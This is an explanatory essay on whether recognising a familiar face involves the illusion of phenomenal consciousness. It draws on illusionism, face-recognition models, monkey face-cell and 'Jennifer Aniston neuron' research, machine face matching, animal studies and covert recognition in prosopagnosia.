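# Does Recognising a Familiar Face Require Any Illusion That Indicates Consciousness?

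## The question and the ideas it rests on

Most people recognise familiar faces many times a day, quickly and without knowing how they do it. Psychologists and neuroscientists treat this as a problem of perception and ask how the brain identifies a particular person from a pattern of light. Face recognition also bears on a dispute in the philosophy of mind. Illusionists hold that consciousness, as people usually conceive of it, doesn't exist, and that it seems to exist because we misrepresent our own mental states. Anyone who takes that view seriously has to say which mental acts involve this misrepresentation. Face recognition is a good test case because it seems to require a mind, yet phones can also do it.

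The question arose in comments on a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. The post estimated the scale of welfare in various animal populations by multiplying the intensity of an average experience, the range of welfare open to an individual, and the number of individuals. It gave nematodes, which are tiny worms, a welfare range of 0.0002 of a human's. That figure was little more than a guess, but with about 10^21 nematodes alive, their total came to about 25 million times that of humanity. One commenter wanted to leave nematodes out because the best-studied species has only 302 neurons, and said that counting such a simple animal felt like a mugging. The discussion then turned to what would make an animal conscious.

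The same commenter had come to favour illusionism, together with the idea that consciousness depends on a simplified model that the brain keeps of its own attention. A second commenter thought this gave far too much importance to a small piece of machinery. They saw no reason why a running cuckoo clock should be unimportant until someone drew a diagram of how its parts fit together. Brains are also full of simplified models. A region that specialises in faces may process an image extensively, identify the person and send the rest of the brain a short summary, "this is Jennifer Aniston", so that other regions can react. Adrenaline in the blood is an even cruder summary, of a threat. It seemed odd to the second commenter that a simplified model of attention should matter enormously to consciousness while a simplified model of a face didn't matter at all.

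The reply's writer guessed that "recognizing faces doesn't require any illusion that would indicate consciousness", but was unsure what counts as an illusion and could imagine very simple illusions turning up everywhere. The second commenter answered that someone would have to propose detailed criteria for which judgements are relevant to consciousness, and the discussion of faces ended there. The guess is plausible, but how good it is depends on what "illusion", "require" and "indicate" mean, and the two commenters had not agreed on any of these.

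### What the illusion is supposed to be

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the system to be in that state. When a person bites into a lemon, for example, there is what the sourness is like for that person, as well as the chemistry on the tongue and the grimace. A laptop with a camera can sort pictures by colour, but few people think there is anything it is like for the laptop to do so.

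Illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist but seems to, because we misrepresent our own mental states. In *Consciousness is not what it seems*, Frankish (2025) contrasts it with a view he calls Cartesian, after René Descartes. On the Cartesian view, a person who says that a dress seems yellow is reporting an inner, private yellow, a "quale" (plural "qualia"), which they know directly and can't be wrong about. Frankish proposes that no such inner yellow exists. Light from the dress sets off a wide pattern of reactions in the brain and body, including beliefs, associations, emotions and a readiness to say "yellow". The brain monitors these reactions only in outline, because people benefit from recognising, comparing and talking about the patterns but don't need every detail. Since the outline leaves out the complexity, a simple quality that the person can't put into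 words seems to be present to them, and this misrepresentation is the illusion of phenomenality.

Frankish accepts that people see yellow dresses and that they are conscious in some sense. For him, consciousness is the pattern of reactions itself. This affects how to read the guess about faces, because an illusionist who says that some illusion "would indicate consciousness" can't mean phenomenal consciousness, which illusionists think nobody has. The word has to refer to whatever the illusionist's theory puts in its place, such as a certain pattern of reactions or having the illusion itself. A consciousness-indicating illusion is therefore any illusion whose presence in a system would be evidence that the system is conscious in that theory's sense.

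Frankish's account also shows why the second commenter had a point. The brain's outline of its own reactions leaves out detail that would be useless to the systems that use it, and "this is Jennifer Aniston" leaves out detail for the same reason. If simplification were enough for an illusion, both would qualify, along with most of what goes on in a nervous system. But an illusion has to misrepresent something, and a summary can omit detail without doing that. When the woman on the screen really is Jennifer Aniston, the judgement that it is her leaves out the angle of her head and the lighting but is still correct.

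It also matters what the summary is about. A first-order representation represents something in the world or the body, as when someone at a stop sees that the bus is coming. A higher-order representation represents another of the system's own mental states, as when the same person notices that they have been daydreaming. "This is Jennifer Aniston" is first-order, because it is about a woman. "I recognise her" and "I'm fairly sure it's her" are higher-order, because they are about the speaker's recognition and confidence. People switch between the two so easily in ordinary speech that they hardly notice the change of subject. A system that could make only the judgement about the woman could not make any judgement about itself, true or false.

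As defined above, first-order judgements can be about one's own body as well as the outside world. In the rubber hand illusion, people come to feel that a fake hand belongs to them. The commenter who doubted that faces involve the right kind of illusion suspected that this one does indicate consciousness of some kind. Yet "that hand is mine" is a judgement about a body, so it is first-order, like the judgement about the actress. Anyone who thinks the hand illusion indicates consciousness but recognising a face does not needs some further reason. The second commenter also found it unclear why the hand should be more relevant than the face.

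### Mistaking a stranger and mistaking oneself

Someone who sees a lookalike in a café and takes her for Jennifer Aniston is making a mistake about the world. Frankish gives similar examples: indoor lighting leads us to misjudge the colour of a dress, a head cold makes good food taste of nothing, and a train pulling out alongside makes us think that our own is moving. He notes that people who suspect such a mistake say "seems" instead of "is". The person in the café can likewise say that the woman seemed to be Aniston. A friend may convince them that she isn't, but will have a hard time convincing them that she didn't look like Aniston to them.

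A passport gate that matches a traveller to someone else's photograph makes the same kind of mistake as the one about the lookalike. We can describe the gate's error completely by mentioning the traveller, the photograph and the wrong match, without mentioning what the gate represents about its own states. So if "illusion" only meant "misidentification", face recognition would sometimes produce illusions, but they would have no obvious connection with consciousness.

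Frankish argues, against the Cartesian view, that we can be wrong even about how things seem to us, because people also have false beliefs about their own experience. Most of us assume that our visual experience is rich and colourful out to the edges. But if you fix your gaze on one point while someone holds up objects at the edge of your visual field, such as a photograph of a well-known actress, you will struggle to say what they are or what colour they have. Our eyes dart about and pick up detail wherever they land, and we mistakenly think we already see the detail that we could get by looking.

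Change blindness raises the same problem for the Cartesian view. If a car in a picture turns from red to green during a flicker of the screen, viewers often fail to notice, even though the light reaching their eyes has changed. Frankish asks what happened to the viewer's inner colours before the viewer noticed. If they turned green, the viewer was wrong about them. If they stayed red until the viewer noticed, then their change came after the noticing and can't explain it. A defender of qualia could accept that people are sometimes wrong about their qualia without giving them up, and Frankish himself says that his problems don't prove the Cartesian view wrong. Here it is enough that the examples show a person can be mistaken about how things are in their own mind, as well as about who is sitting in a café.

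Another of Frankish's cases shows how the two kinds of mistake get mixed up. You look for the pickles in the fridge, don't see them, look again, and find the jar on the middle shelf. You can miss a friend in a crowd in the same way. Missing the friend is a failure to pick out something in the world, while being sure that you had a complete picture of the crowd all along, with every face in it, is a mistake about your experience. A program could miss a face in a photograph without having any belief about how complete its picture was.

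The illusion of phenomenality, as illusionists mean it, is the misrepresentation of one's own states as having private, felt qualities. Other mistakes about oneself don't necessarily involve it. A man who wrongly thinks he is good with faces has a false belief about his abilities. Someone who thinks their peripheral vision is sharp has a false belief about their experience, but one could correct it without questioning the idea that experience is made of private, felt qualities. Similarly, a recogniser could be wrong about strangers, and about how well it recognises them, without representing its own states as having such qualities.

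### "Require" and "indicate"

The guess about faces contains two verbs that are easy to run together, and between them they cover three different questions.

One question is whether any system could recognise faces without the illusion. A single clear case would show that one could, even if the case were rare or the system recognised faces in a very different way. The case could be a machine, an animal or a person with an unusual brain injury.

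Whether recognition requires the illusion is a separate question from whether the two normally occur together in humans. Almost everyone who multiplies two large numbers in their head has to concentrate, which has to do with how humans are built, but a pocket calculator gets the same answer without concentrating. Similarly, healthy adults who recognise a face might almost always believe they are having a felt experience of it, and this would leave open whether the experience, or the belief in it, contributed to the recognition.

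Then there is evidence. Suppose that we come across an unfamiliar system, an octopus or a program, and find that it can tell people apart by their faces. Should we become more confident that it has the illusion? Write R for success at recognition and I for the presence of the illusion. The rule for updating on evidence is:

odds of I after seeing R = odds of I before × P(R given I) / P(R given not-I)

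Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 10 per cent chance that the system has the illusion, which is odds of 1 to 9. If 90 per cent of systems with the illusion can recognise faces, and 80 per cent of systems without it can too, the fraction is 1.125 and a success raises the observer's estimate to about 11 per cent. If only 10 per cent of systems without the illusion could recognise faces, the fraction would be 9 and the estimate would rise to 50 per cent. Recognition doesn't require the illusion in either case, since some systems manage without it, but in the second case it is still good evidence for the illusion. If recognition did require the illusion, no system without it could succeed, so the bottom of the fraction would be zero and one success would prove that the system has the illusion.

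So recognition may still be evidence of consciousness even if it doesn't require the illusion. That depends largely on which systems one is comparing. *Only mammals and birds are sentient*, a forum essay on the neuropsychologist Nicholas Humphrey's theory, describes his view that all sentient animals (animals that have felt sensations) play with their senses, so a species that never does so probably isn't sentient. He also treats seeking out sensations for their own sake as strong evidence of sentience, though some sentient animals may not do it. But he accepts that a machine with no sentience could copy both behaviours. The inference works for mammals and birds because they have much the same neural circuitry as humans and so probably behave this way for the same reason, but we can't assume that of a machine.

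If people can do something while unaware of what they are responding to, an animal's doing it is poor evidence of awareness. Mason and Lavery (2022), whose abstract a commenter quotes under *Only mammals and birds are sentient*, apply this test to research on fish pain. They reject a list of supposed signs of sentience, including telling one stimulus from another, because the same responses occur in unaware humans, in mammals and birds without a functioning forebrain, in spinal cords cut off from the brain, or in plants and protozoa. Recognising one person across changes of hairstyle and lighting is much harder than telling two stimuli apart, so the abstract doesn't settle whether it indicates awareness, but anyone who thinks the extra difficulty brings awareness with it has to argue for that.

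### What hangs on the answer

A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. Many people think that consciousness is what gives a being this status, so for them the test for consciousness determines which beings have it. If telling individuals apart were a mark of consciousness, any animal that could learn to distinguish one keeper from another would have a claim to moral status, and so would a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face. If only judgements about one's own states count, the phone has no such claim, and perhaps many animals don't either.

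According to *Only mammals and birds are sentient*, if Humphrey is right, better conditions for fish and shrimp may relieve no suffering. The essay treats his theory as a hypothesis and concludes that fish and shrimp still count morally for now, because there are so many of them that even a small chance of sentience matters. Readers also disputed the evidence, citing octopuses that play and bumblebees that roll balls for no apparent reward.

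The two commenters who had argued about Jennifer Aniston disagreed in a similar way about nematodes. One thought that a worm plainly cares about avoiding damage to its body, and that it would be strange to give it no moral weight merely because it doesn't represent itself as caring. The other thought that an illusion as basic as "this is bad!" might be enough for moral weight, but doubted that nematodes have even that. On the second view, the judgement "This is Jennifer Aniston" would carry little moral weight even if some illusion did come with it, because it doesn't represent anything as good or bad for the one who makes it.

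For machines, the difficulty starts with the question itself. *No ghost in the machine*, an essay on the welfare of AI systems, describes a common research plan that assumes realism about consciousness. Its author has some sympathy for the plan but expects it to fail if people follow it to the letter. An illusionist would add that even humans lack phenomenal consciousness, so it is the wrong thing to look for in a face-recognition program.

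The philosopher Kammerer goes further and denies that phenomenal consciousness has the special role in grounding value and moral status that most people give it. His argument presupposes that minds are nothing more than material processes and that introspection misdescribes phenomenal consciousness, so a dualist has no reason to accept it. But if he is right, showing that a fish recognises its keeper without any illusion about its own experience would not by itself show that the fish doesn't matter morally.

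## How a face is turned into a name

To name Jennifer Aniston when she appears on television, a viewer's brain has to use a pattern of light to pick out one woman among the thousands of people the viewer knows by sight. Psychologists still describe this process largely in terms of a model that Vicki Bruce and Andy Young published in 1986. In *Faces, people and the brain*, Young (2018) calls the model a first attempt that has proved surprisingly resilient, and says that he and Bruce took much of its layout from models of how people read words.

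### From the image to the person

The visual system first produces a structural code, a description of the face that leaves out passing features, such as the hairstyle, and keeps lasting ones, such as how the eyes, nose and mouth are arranged. Abid (2022), in *Recognition and the perception–cognition divide*, explains that the codes for recognising people also leave out the expression but keep the angle from which the viewer sees the face. We have to recognise a friend whether she is smiling or scowling, so Bruce and Young proposed that separate processes analyse identity and expression in parallel.

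The code then goes to the face recognition units. The viewer has one unit for each face they know, and each unit stores structural codes from earlier sightings of that face. The more closely the new code resembles the stored ones, the stronger the unit's signal, and a strong signal indicates that the face is familiar. The next step is the person identity node, which represents Aniston herself, so either her face or her voice can activate it. The node connects to what the viewer remembers about her, such as the parts she has played.

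Name generation is the last step in the model, as shown in the diagram that Duchaine and Yovel (2008) reprint in *Face Recognition*. Everyday slips fit this order. We see a man at the bus stop and are sure we know him but can't think who he is, or we know that he works at the pharmacy but can't come up with his name.

These steps represent the look of a face, its likeness to a face seen earlier, a person, and a word, all of which is first-order. The recognition unit responds to the structural code, which is a state of the viewer's own brain, but that doesn't mean it represents that state. A petrol gauge responds to the current in a wire, yet it represents the amount of petrol in the tank, because that is what drivers use it for. Similarly, the recognition unit's signal rises and falls depending on whose face is in view, and later steps use it to pick out a person. If taking input from an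 earlier state were enough for higher-order representation, almost every cell in the nervous system would have it.

Face recognition does produce ordinary illusions. If you join the top half of one celebrity's face to the bottom half of another's, they seem to form a stranger's face. Duchaine and Yovel describe an experiment in which people had to name one half and ignore the other. They took much longer when the halves lined up than when one was shifted out of line, and the difference disappeared when the faces were upside down. The effect seems to come from processing an upright face as a whole, which is also how people normally recognise one. The illusion is therefore closely tied to human recognition, but it is a mistake about the world, like taking a lookalike for Aniston.

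Bruce and Young did not specify what a recognition unit stores, which turned out to be the hard part. In *Representations for face recognition*, Burton (2026) argues that researchers, himself included, long assumed that the unit stored the essence of a face, such as the exact layout of its features or an average of many photographs. But photographs of one person vary a great deal. He and his colleagues gave British viewers forty photographs, twenty each of two Dutch television presenters, and asked them to sort the pictures by person without telling them how many people to expect. The British viewers made 7.7 piles on average, while Dutch viewers, who knew the presenters, made two piles almost without error. The British viewers hardly ever put both presenters in the same pile, but they couldn't see that very different photographs showed the same person.

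Burton concludes that getting to know a face means learning the range of ways that face can look. Knowing one person's range doesn't help much with another's. When he and his colleagues analysed how photographs of Tom Cruise differ from each other, they could use the dimensions they found to rebuild a new photograph of Cruise quite accurately, but they couldn't do this with dimensions from photographs of Hugh Jackman. This would explain why people are so poor at matching strangers' faces. Viewers who had the target's picture in front of them were right about 70 per cent of the time when shown line-ups of good photographs taken on the same day. Passport officers are typically no better at such tasks than anyone else.

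On this account, two people who know Aniston's face represent it differently because they have seen her on different occasions, and neither could put what they have learned into words. So the representation is somewhat private and ineffable, as people take experience to be. But it represents her face, and the viewer can have it without misrepresenting anything.

### Face cells in monkeys and the Aniston neuron

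Bruce and Young's model describes functions but not how neurons carry them out. Much of what neuroscientists know about that comes from macaques, which have a chain of small regions called face patches along the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. Many cells in these patches respond more strongly to faces than to anything else. In 2017 Chang and Tsao proposed a simple rule for what the cells do in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*. According to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*, they showed two macaques 2,000 faces, one at a time, each with a known position on 50 axes of variation. They recorded from 205 cells and found that a cell's firing rate was proportional to the face's position along a single axis. Changes in features that the axis left out did not affect the cell's firing rate.

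In a later paper, She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, write the rule as a formula:

r = c · f + c₀

Here r is the cell's response, f is a list of numbers describing the shape and texture of the face, c is a list of weights that gives the cell's preferred axis, and c₀ is a constant. In a toy version with two features, eye spacing and jaw width, suppose a cell has weights (2, 1) and a constant of 10. A face with wide-set eyes and features (3, 0) gives a response of 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 10 = 16. A wide-jawed face with features (0, 6) also gives 16, so this cell can't distinguish the two. A neighbouring cell with weights (1, −1) and the same constant can, because its response is 13 to the first face and 4 to the second.

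Chang and Tsao checked for this confusion in real cells. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Deciphering the Enigma of How Faces are Encoded in the Brain*, they engineered faces that looked drastically different but drew identical responses from single cells. The combined responses of many cells avoid this confusion. Scientific American's *How We Save Face* reports that an algorithm re-created the faces the monkeys were looking at from the responses of the 205 cells, 106 in one patch and 99 in another.

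Tsao said that they had cracked the code for facial identity. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on the paper, reply that the evidence doesn't support this. Researchers had long known that face cells fire at different rates to different faces, and had already suggested that whole populations of cells identify individuals. Describing a face is also different from recognising it. Someone who reconstructs a face from the cells' activity learns what it looks like, but not whether the monkey knows who it is. The axes may also be less face-like than they sound. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) reports that when researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between realistic images of macaques, cells in two of the front patches responded mostly to local features and hardly at all to particular combinations.

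To study familiarity, She and colleagues compared responses to 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces with responses to 36 that the animals knew, either from daily contact or from a month or more of daily pictures and videos. For roughly the first tenth of a second, cells in a patch near the front of the temporal lobe used the same axis for both. After about 105 milliseconds, the axis for familiar faces changed direction. A decoder trained on unfamiliar faces could recover the features of a familiar face from the early responses but did badly with the later ones. So the same cells seem to carry a description of the face first and then, in a different code, a memory of it.

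The code also shifts from detecting a face to telling one face from another. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed three macaques 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each, while the animals simply kept their eyes on the pictures. At first the face cells responded along an axis that separates faces from other things. At around 100 milliseconds, the code changed in less than 20 milliseconds. In one patch, 62 per cent of the cells clearly reversed their tuning within the main dimensions that had served detection, and responses to finer features that distinguish one face from another emerged. The switch came later in a patch further forward, so the researchers attribute it to local circuits rather than feedback from that patch.

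The neurons that made Aniston a standard example lie deeper, in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming memories. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from 993 units, meaning single neurons or small clusters of them, in eight patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate where their seizures began. The researchers showed the patients varied pictures, noted which ones made a unit fire, and then showed further views of the same people and places. Of the 132 units that responded to at least one picture, 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, landmark or object. One unit in the hippocampus, tested with 87 pictures, fired to photographs of Aniston on her own and hardly at all to the others, including photographs of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a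 drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and her written name.

A unit that fires in response to a written name must represent more than a face. It behaves more like Bruce and Young's person identity node. *Simple and complex cells revisited*, a paper on models of object recognition, places it in a similar sequence, in which information about identity passes from the face-selective regions to the hippocampus, where it combines with other information, such as speech, to form an abstract concept of a person.

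Later recordings complicated the idea of one cell for one person. The Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. In 2015 Matias Ison and colleagues showed patients composite pictures of a person at a landmark, and some cells that had responded only to the person began to respond to the landmark as well. Such cells seem to represent people together with what the patient associates with them. More than one cell probably responds to Aniston. The researchers recorded about a thousand units and showed a hundred or so pictures per session, so they would almost never have found her cell if it were the only one among many millions. These cells also tend to fire when patients report having seen the picture, which is evidence about awareness, but they still represent Aniston, or Aniston and Kudrow.

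### A match worked through

A phone or a passport gate does the same job with far less. A neural network turns each photograph into an embedding, which in practice is a list of a hundred numbers or more. Training adjusts the network until photographs of the same person get similar lists and photographs of different people get dissimilar ones. Engineers at Google popularised one way of doing this in 2015 with a system called FaceNet. It uses photographs in threes: a photograph x, another photograph x⁺ of the same person, and a photograph x⁻ of someone else. Training tries to reduce this quantity, the triplet loss:

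L = max(0, ‖e(x) − e(x⁺)‖² − ‖e(x) − e(x⁻)‖² + m)

Here e(x) is the embedding of x, the double bars give the distance between two embeddings, and m is a margin that the engineers choose. The loss is zero when the squared distance to the stranger's photograph exceeds the squared distance to the matching one by at least m. Otherwise, the training procedure changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this for a huge number of sets of three photographs.

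After training, the program can compare faces. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that the program has stored A = (0.8, 0.6) with the label "Jennifer Aniston" and B = (0, 1) with the label "Halle Berry". A camera takes a new picture and the network turns it into p = (0.6, 0.8). A common measure of likeness is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists when one draws them as arrows. All three arrows here have length 1, so it is enough to multiply matching entries and add the results:

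A · p = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

B · p = 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.80

With a threshold of 0.90, only A passes and the program prints "Jennifer Aniston". With a threshold of 0.97, neither face would pass and the program would give no name. With 0.75, both would pass and the program would need a further rule, such as taking the higher score. The squared distance from p to A is 0.08 and from p to B is 0.40. If the new picture is of Aniston and the margin is 0.2, the loss is max(0, 0.08 − 0.40 + 0.2) = 0, which means training has already separated the two people enough that no correction is needed.

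Every term in this calculation is easy to check. A and B describe faces in stored photographs, p describes the face in the new one, and 0.96 and 0.80 measure how alike the faces are. An engineer picked the threshold of 0.90, perhaps after looking at how often the program makes mistakes, but the program contains only the number, not what the engineer learned. The engineer may read 0.96 as a level of confidence, although the program only compares it with 0.90. No term represents the program, its state or how the face seems to it, so the calculation contains nothing that could misrepresent such a state.

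The network that produces the embeddings is harder to check because it has so many weights. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, found units in a face-recognition network that responded selectively to particular identities. These units also helped to tell apart faces that were new to the network. Nobody had designed them individually, so one might wonder whether training could also produce an unintended description of the network's own states.

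A face-recognition model can learn to represent something that nobody designed it to represent. Burton and his colleagues built a simple statistical model to identify twenty people, half of them men and half women. They never labelled the photographs by sex, yet a single dimension correctly separated men from women in over 99 per cent of the images of these people. But the photographs contained information about sex, and it helped to tell the twenty people apart. A photograph of Aniston contains no information about the program that will process it, and a description of the program's states would not obviously help to distinguish her from Berry. Such a description could still exist somewhere in a large network, but the task gives us no reason to expect one.

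Burton describes current face-recognition systems as extremely accurate. In simple matching tests, they now do better than most people who don't know the faces, though it is less clear whether they would beat people who do. They also learn from far more examples than people do. Burton and his colleagues estimate that a person knows about 5,000 faces, whereas Clearview AI's system draws on 50 billion images. At one image a second, a person would need more than 1,500 years to look at them all. So these systems are good evidence about what the task requires, but weaker evidence about how humans do it.

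### Wasps and sheep

Some animals with very small brains can recognise individuals. The paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus* lives in small colonies with a pecking order, and its members have varied facial markings. In 2002 Elizabeth Tibbetts painted over the markings of some wasps and put paint on others without changing their pattern. Nestmates attacked the wasps with altered faces more than the others, but the aggression died down as the nestmates got used to the new look.

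In 2011 Michael Sheehan and Tibbetts tested the wasps in a T-shaped maze, where one of two images always marked the way to escape a mild electric shock. The wasps learned to tell two wasp faces apart faster and more accurately than they learned simple patterns, caterpillars or wasp faces with the antennae digitally removed. A closely related species that doesn't recognise individuals by their faces had no such advantage. A wasp's brain has about a million neurons or fewer, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human's.

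Sheep can recognise familiar human faces in photographs. In 2017 Franziska Knolle and colleagues at Cambridge used food rewards to train eight sheep to choose photographs of four celebrities, including Barack Obama and Emma Watson. The sheep then chose the celebrity over an unfamiliar person about eight times in ten, compared with the five expected from guessing. When new photographs showed the celebrities from an angle, this fell to about two in three. The sheep also chose a photograph of their handler over one of a stranger about seven times in ten, without any training on the handler's picture.

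The change of angle matters because, as Burton stresses, remembering a picture is much easier than recognising a person across different pictures. A sheep that had only memorised one photograph of Obama should have done no better than chance with a new one. The test with the handler is even stronger evidence, since the sheep had to match a living person to a flat image.

The studies show that a small nervous system can learn to tell individual faces apart, and the animals had no use for a description of their own experience in the maze or in earning food rewards. But the studies can't show that recognition happens without the illusion of phenomenality. Nobody can inspect every step of the computation in a sheep's brain, and the maze experiment doesn't rule out that wasps have the illusion.

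### Does recognition belong to perception or to cognition?

Someone might still suspect that real recognition involves more of the mind than a match does. Philosophers distinguish perception, such as seeing or tasting, from cognition, such as judging or reasoning, and cognition seems closer to self-reflection. Abid argues that recognition is a hybrid, part perception and part cognition. By recognition he means registering that one has observed a particular person or thing before, possibly years ago, rather than keeping track of something briefly hidden, such as a cyclist who passes behind a truck.

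Abid's argument for the perceptual part relies on viewpoint. He holds that a mental response is at least partly perceptual if it changes with the viewer's perspective, because perception changes in this way (a tree looks bigger from close up) and thought on its own doesn't. In one study he cites, people saw 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each. When they later had to choose between a picture they had seen and one of the same object in a different state or pose, they chose correctly 87 per cent of the time. In another study, people tested after half an hour noticed well over 80 per cent of the time that a picture was now a mirror image. Mirror reversal changes the viewer's perspective on an object without hiding or revealing any part of it, so Abid counts the second result as good evidence that recognition is sensitive to viewpoint.

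Burton cites the same two studies as evidence of how well people remember pictures, which he thinks is a different ability from recognising a person. Switching to another photograph makes little difference when the face is familiar. So the results may reflect memory for images and reveal little about how anyone recognises Aniston. Abid's partial answer is that people seem to store information both with and without the viewpoint, and use whichever suits the task.

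The argument for the cognitive part is more directly about faces. A recognition unit keeps storing its structural codes when the person is out of sight. On a common view, perceptual representations depend on a present stimulus, so the stored codes count as cognitive, and recognition requires them. Abid admits that the argument fails if some perceptual representations don't need a present stimulus. A possible example is the visual system's assumption that light comes from above, though he is inclined to think that the system merely behaves as if it assumed this.

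If Abid is right, the cognitive part is a stored description of a face and, like the structural code, isn't about the viewer. The recognition units don't reason with the viewer's general knowledge either. In Abid's example, remembering that Marcus is from Seattle may make the unit for Marcus's face more active, but the unit can't use the information about Seattle. Abid also separates recognition from the judgement that one has seen something before. Bertrand Russell gave the example of a horse returning to its stable, and Abid thinks it plausible that some animals and infants recognise things without making that judgement.

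Abid leaves open whether face-recognition devices literally recognise people or do so only figuratively, as a thermostat "knows" the temperature. In his dissertation, *Recognition is an Interface Between Perception and Cognition*, Abid (2023) argues that no set of more basic mental capacities fully accounts for recognition. He rejects the idea that a person recognises someone by matching a present impression with a past one, even if models of the brain's inner workings include such matching. If he is right, the comparison of A, B and p is not recognition in the full sense, the phone is a weaker counterexample than it seemed, and the argument depends more on the wasps and the sheep. But even if recognition can't be broken down into simpler capacities, it doesn't follow that it contains an illusion.

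Part of Abid's definition seems to bring in the observer, because to recognise Aniston is to register that one has observed her before. The content of this recognition might be that this woman is the same as that woman from earlier, which is entirely about her. Or it might be "that woman whom I have observed before", which mentions the observer and raises the question of whether an animal would need a concept of observation to recognise anything. Abid leaves this open. But even the version with "I" in it only concerns whether she has come into view in the past, which a security camera could log. It attributes no felt quality to anyone's state, and it is true if the viewer has seen Aniston before.

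## How recognition, awareness and familiarity come apart

Wasps and sheep can't report what they are aware of, so experiments on them don't settle whether awareness comes with recognition. People can, and since the 1980s neuropsychologists have found patients who say they don't recognise a face but still respond to its identity. Psychologists call this covert recognition. If the patients' reports are accurate, a person's brain can register whose face they are seeing without the person being aware of it.

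### Patients who respond to faces they can't identify

Prosopagnosia is an inability to recognise familiar people by their faces, usually caused by brain damage. Patients still see faces, and they can often recognise the same people by their voices. A patient who looks at his wife knows that a woman is in front of him and may be able to describe her, but he can't tell from her face that she is his wife.

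Bauer (1984), in *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia*, looked for signs of recognition in one patient's skin conductance. When something matters to a person, their sweat glands become more active and their skin conducts electricity slightly better. In the guilty knowledge test, a lie detection method, an examiner reads out several possible details of a crime and looks for a stronger skin response to the true one. Bauer showed the patient faces of celebrities and of his own family, and gave him five names for each face. The patient couldn't identify any of the faces, and when he had to choose a name, he did no better than the one in five expected from guessing. His skin responses distinguished the right names from the wrong ones far more accurately than his choices did.

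Tranel and Damasio (1985), in *Knowledge without awareness*, report a similar result from a test that didn't use names. Two patients produced frequent and large skin responses to the faces of people they had once known but could no longer recognise, and not to unfamiliar faces. So something in the brain distinguished known faces from unknown ones. Unlike Bauer's test with names, this test doesn't show that the brain registered which known person each face belonged to.

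Sweating is also a crude response. In 1987 Edward de Haan, Andrew Young and Freda Newcombe found more specific effects in PH, a man who couldn't recognise faces after a head injury. PH was faster to decide that two photographs showed the same person when he had known that person before the injury. When he sorted printed names by occupation, for instance into politicians and others, he was slower if the face beside the name belonged to someone from the wrong group. So the face must have activated some information about the person's occupation. Yet when asked which of two faces was familiar, PH performed at chance.

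PH also learned to pair a face with its true name more easily than with someone else's. Researchers have used this test more than any other, but its results are ambiguous. According to *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for “Covert Recognition” in Prosopagnosia*, faster relearning could mean that recognition works normally outside awareness, or that recognition is impaired but has left traces. Someone who has forgotten her school French will probably relearn the real words faster than she would learn invented ones, but we wouldn't conclude that her French is intact but unconscious.

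A patient known as FE woke from a two-week coma in 1983 unable to recognise his wife and children by sight. Bobes, Lopera and colleagues (2004), in *Brain Potentials Reflect Residual Face Processing in a Case of Prosopagnosia*, report that he recognised one of fifty family photographs and none of eight celebrities. They also showed him pairs of faces, one of someone he knew and one of a stranger. He did no better than chance when asked which person he recognised, but he tended to choose the person he knew when asked which face looked more trustworthy or felt vaguely familiar. His skin also responded more strongly the better he knew the person. Because FE's choices depended on the question, it is hard to say simply whether he was aware of knowing the faces.

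Not every patient shows covert recognition. *Recognition impairments and face imagery* (Young, Humphreys and colleagues, 1994) contrasts PH with HJA, who can't combine the features of a face into a coherent whole and shows no covert recognition on indirect tests. *Imagery and perception in acquired prosopagnosia* (Barton, Duchaine and Albonico, 2025), a study of 23 patients, supports the view that prosopagnosia has several forms. Patients whose damage was limited to the occipitotemporal regions, towards the back and underside of the brain, had trouble perceiving the shape of a face but could still imagine famous faces fairly well. Two patients with damage further forward perceived faces almost normally but were very poor at imagining them. The study didn't test covert recognition, but its results suggest one reason why covert recognition might vary. Patients who still have stored memories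 of faces might weakly match a poorly perceived face to one of them, which isn't possible for patients who have lost those memories.

### A network with no part for awareness

*Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property* (Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera, 1993) used a small neural network to challenge the view that covert recognition occurs when brain damage disconnects a working face-recognition system from another part of the brain that makes its results conscious. The network had units for the look of a face, for facts about the person and for the person's name, with further units in between. Training adjusted the connections until each face brought up the right facts and name. The researchers then damaged the part that corresponded to visual processing.

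The damaged network named faces poorly but still showed covert recognition in three kinds of task. It relearned true pairings of face and name faster than false ones, it settled into a stable response sooner for familiar faces, and the faces still affected how it classified names. The network had no part that produced awareness, so the damage can't have disconnected one. Knowledge of each face was spread over many connections, and those that survived held enough of it to affect its performance on these tasks.

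A toy example shows how this could work. Suppose a name unit has to reach an activation of 1.0 before the network gives the name. Before the damage, Aniston's face contributes 1.2 to her name unit, which is enough. After the damage it contributes 0.4, so the network can't name her. A hint that contributes 0.7 isn't enough on its own either, but together with her face it brings the total to 1.1, and the network gives the name. A tester who only asked for names would miss the recognition that measuring the effect of hints would reveal.

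The example is too simple to explain why patients do so badly when they have to choose between names, because if Aniston's unit is at 0.4 and the others are at zero, picking the most active unit would always give the right answer. But damage also disturbs the other units. If their activity varies around 0.35 from trial to trial, one of them will often be more active than hers, even though hers is slightly more active on average. A measure that combines many trials can detect this small difference, so on this account covert tests are simply more sensitive than overt ones.

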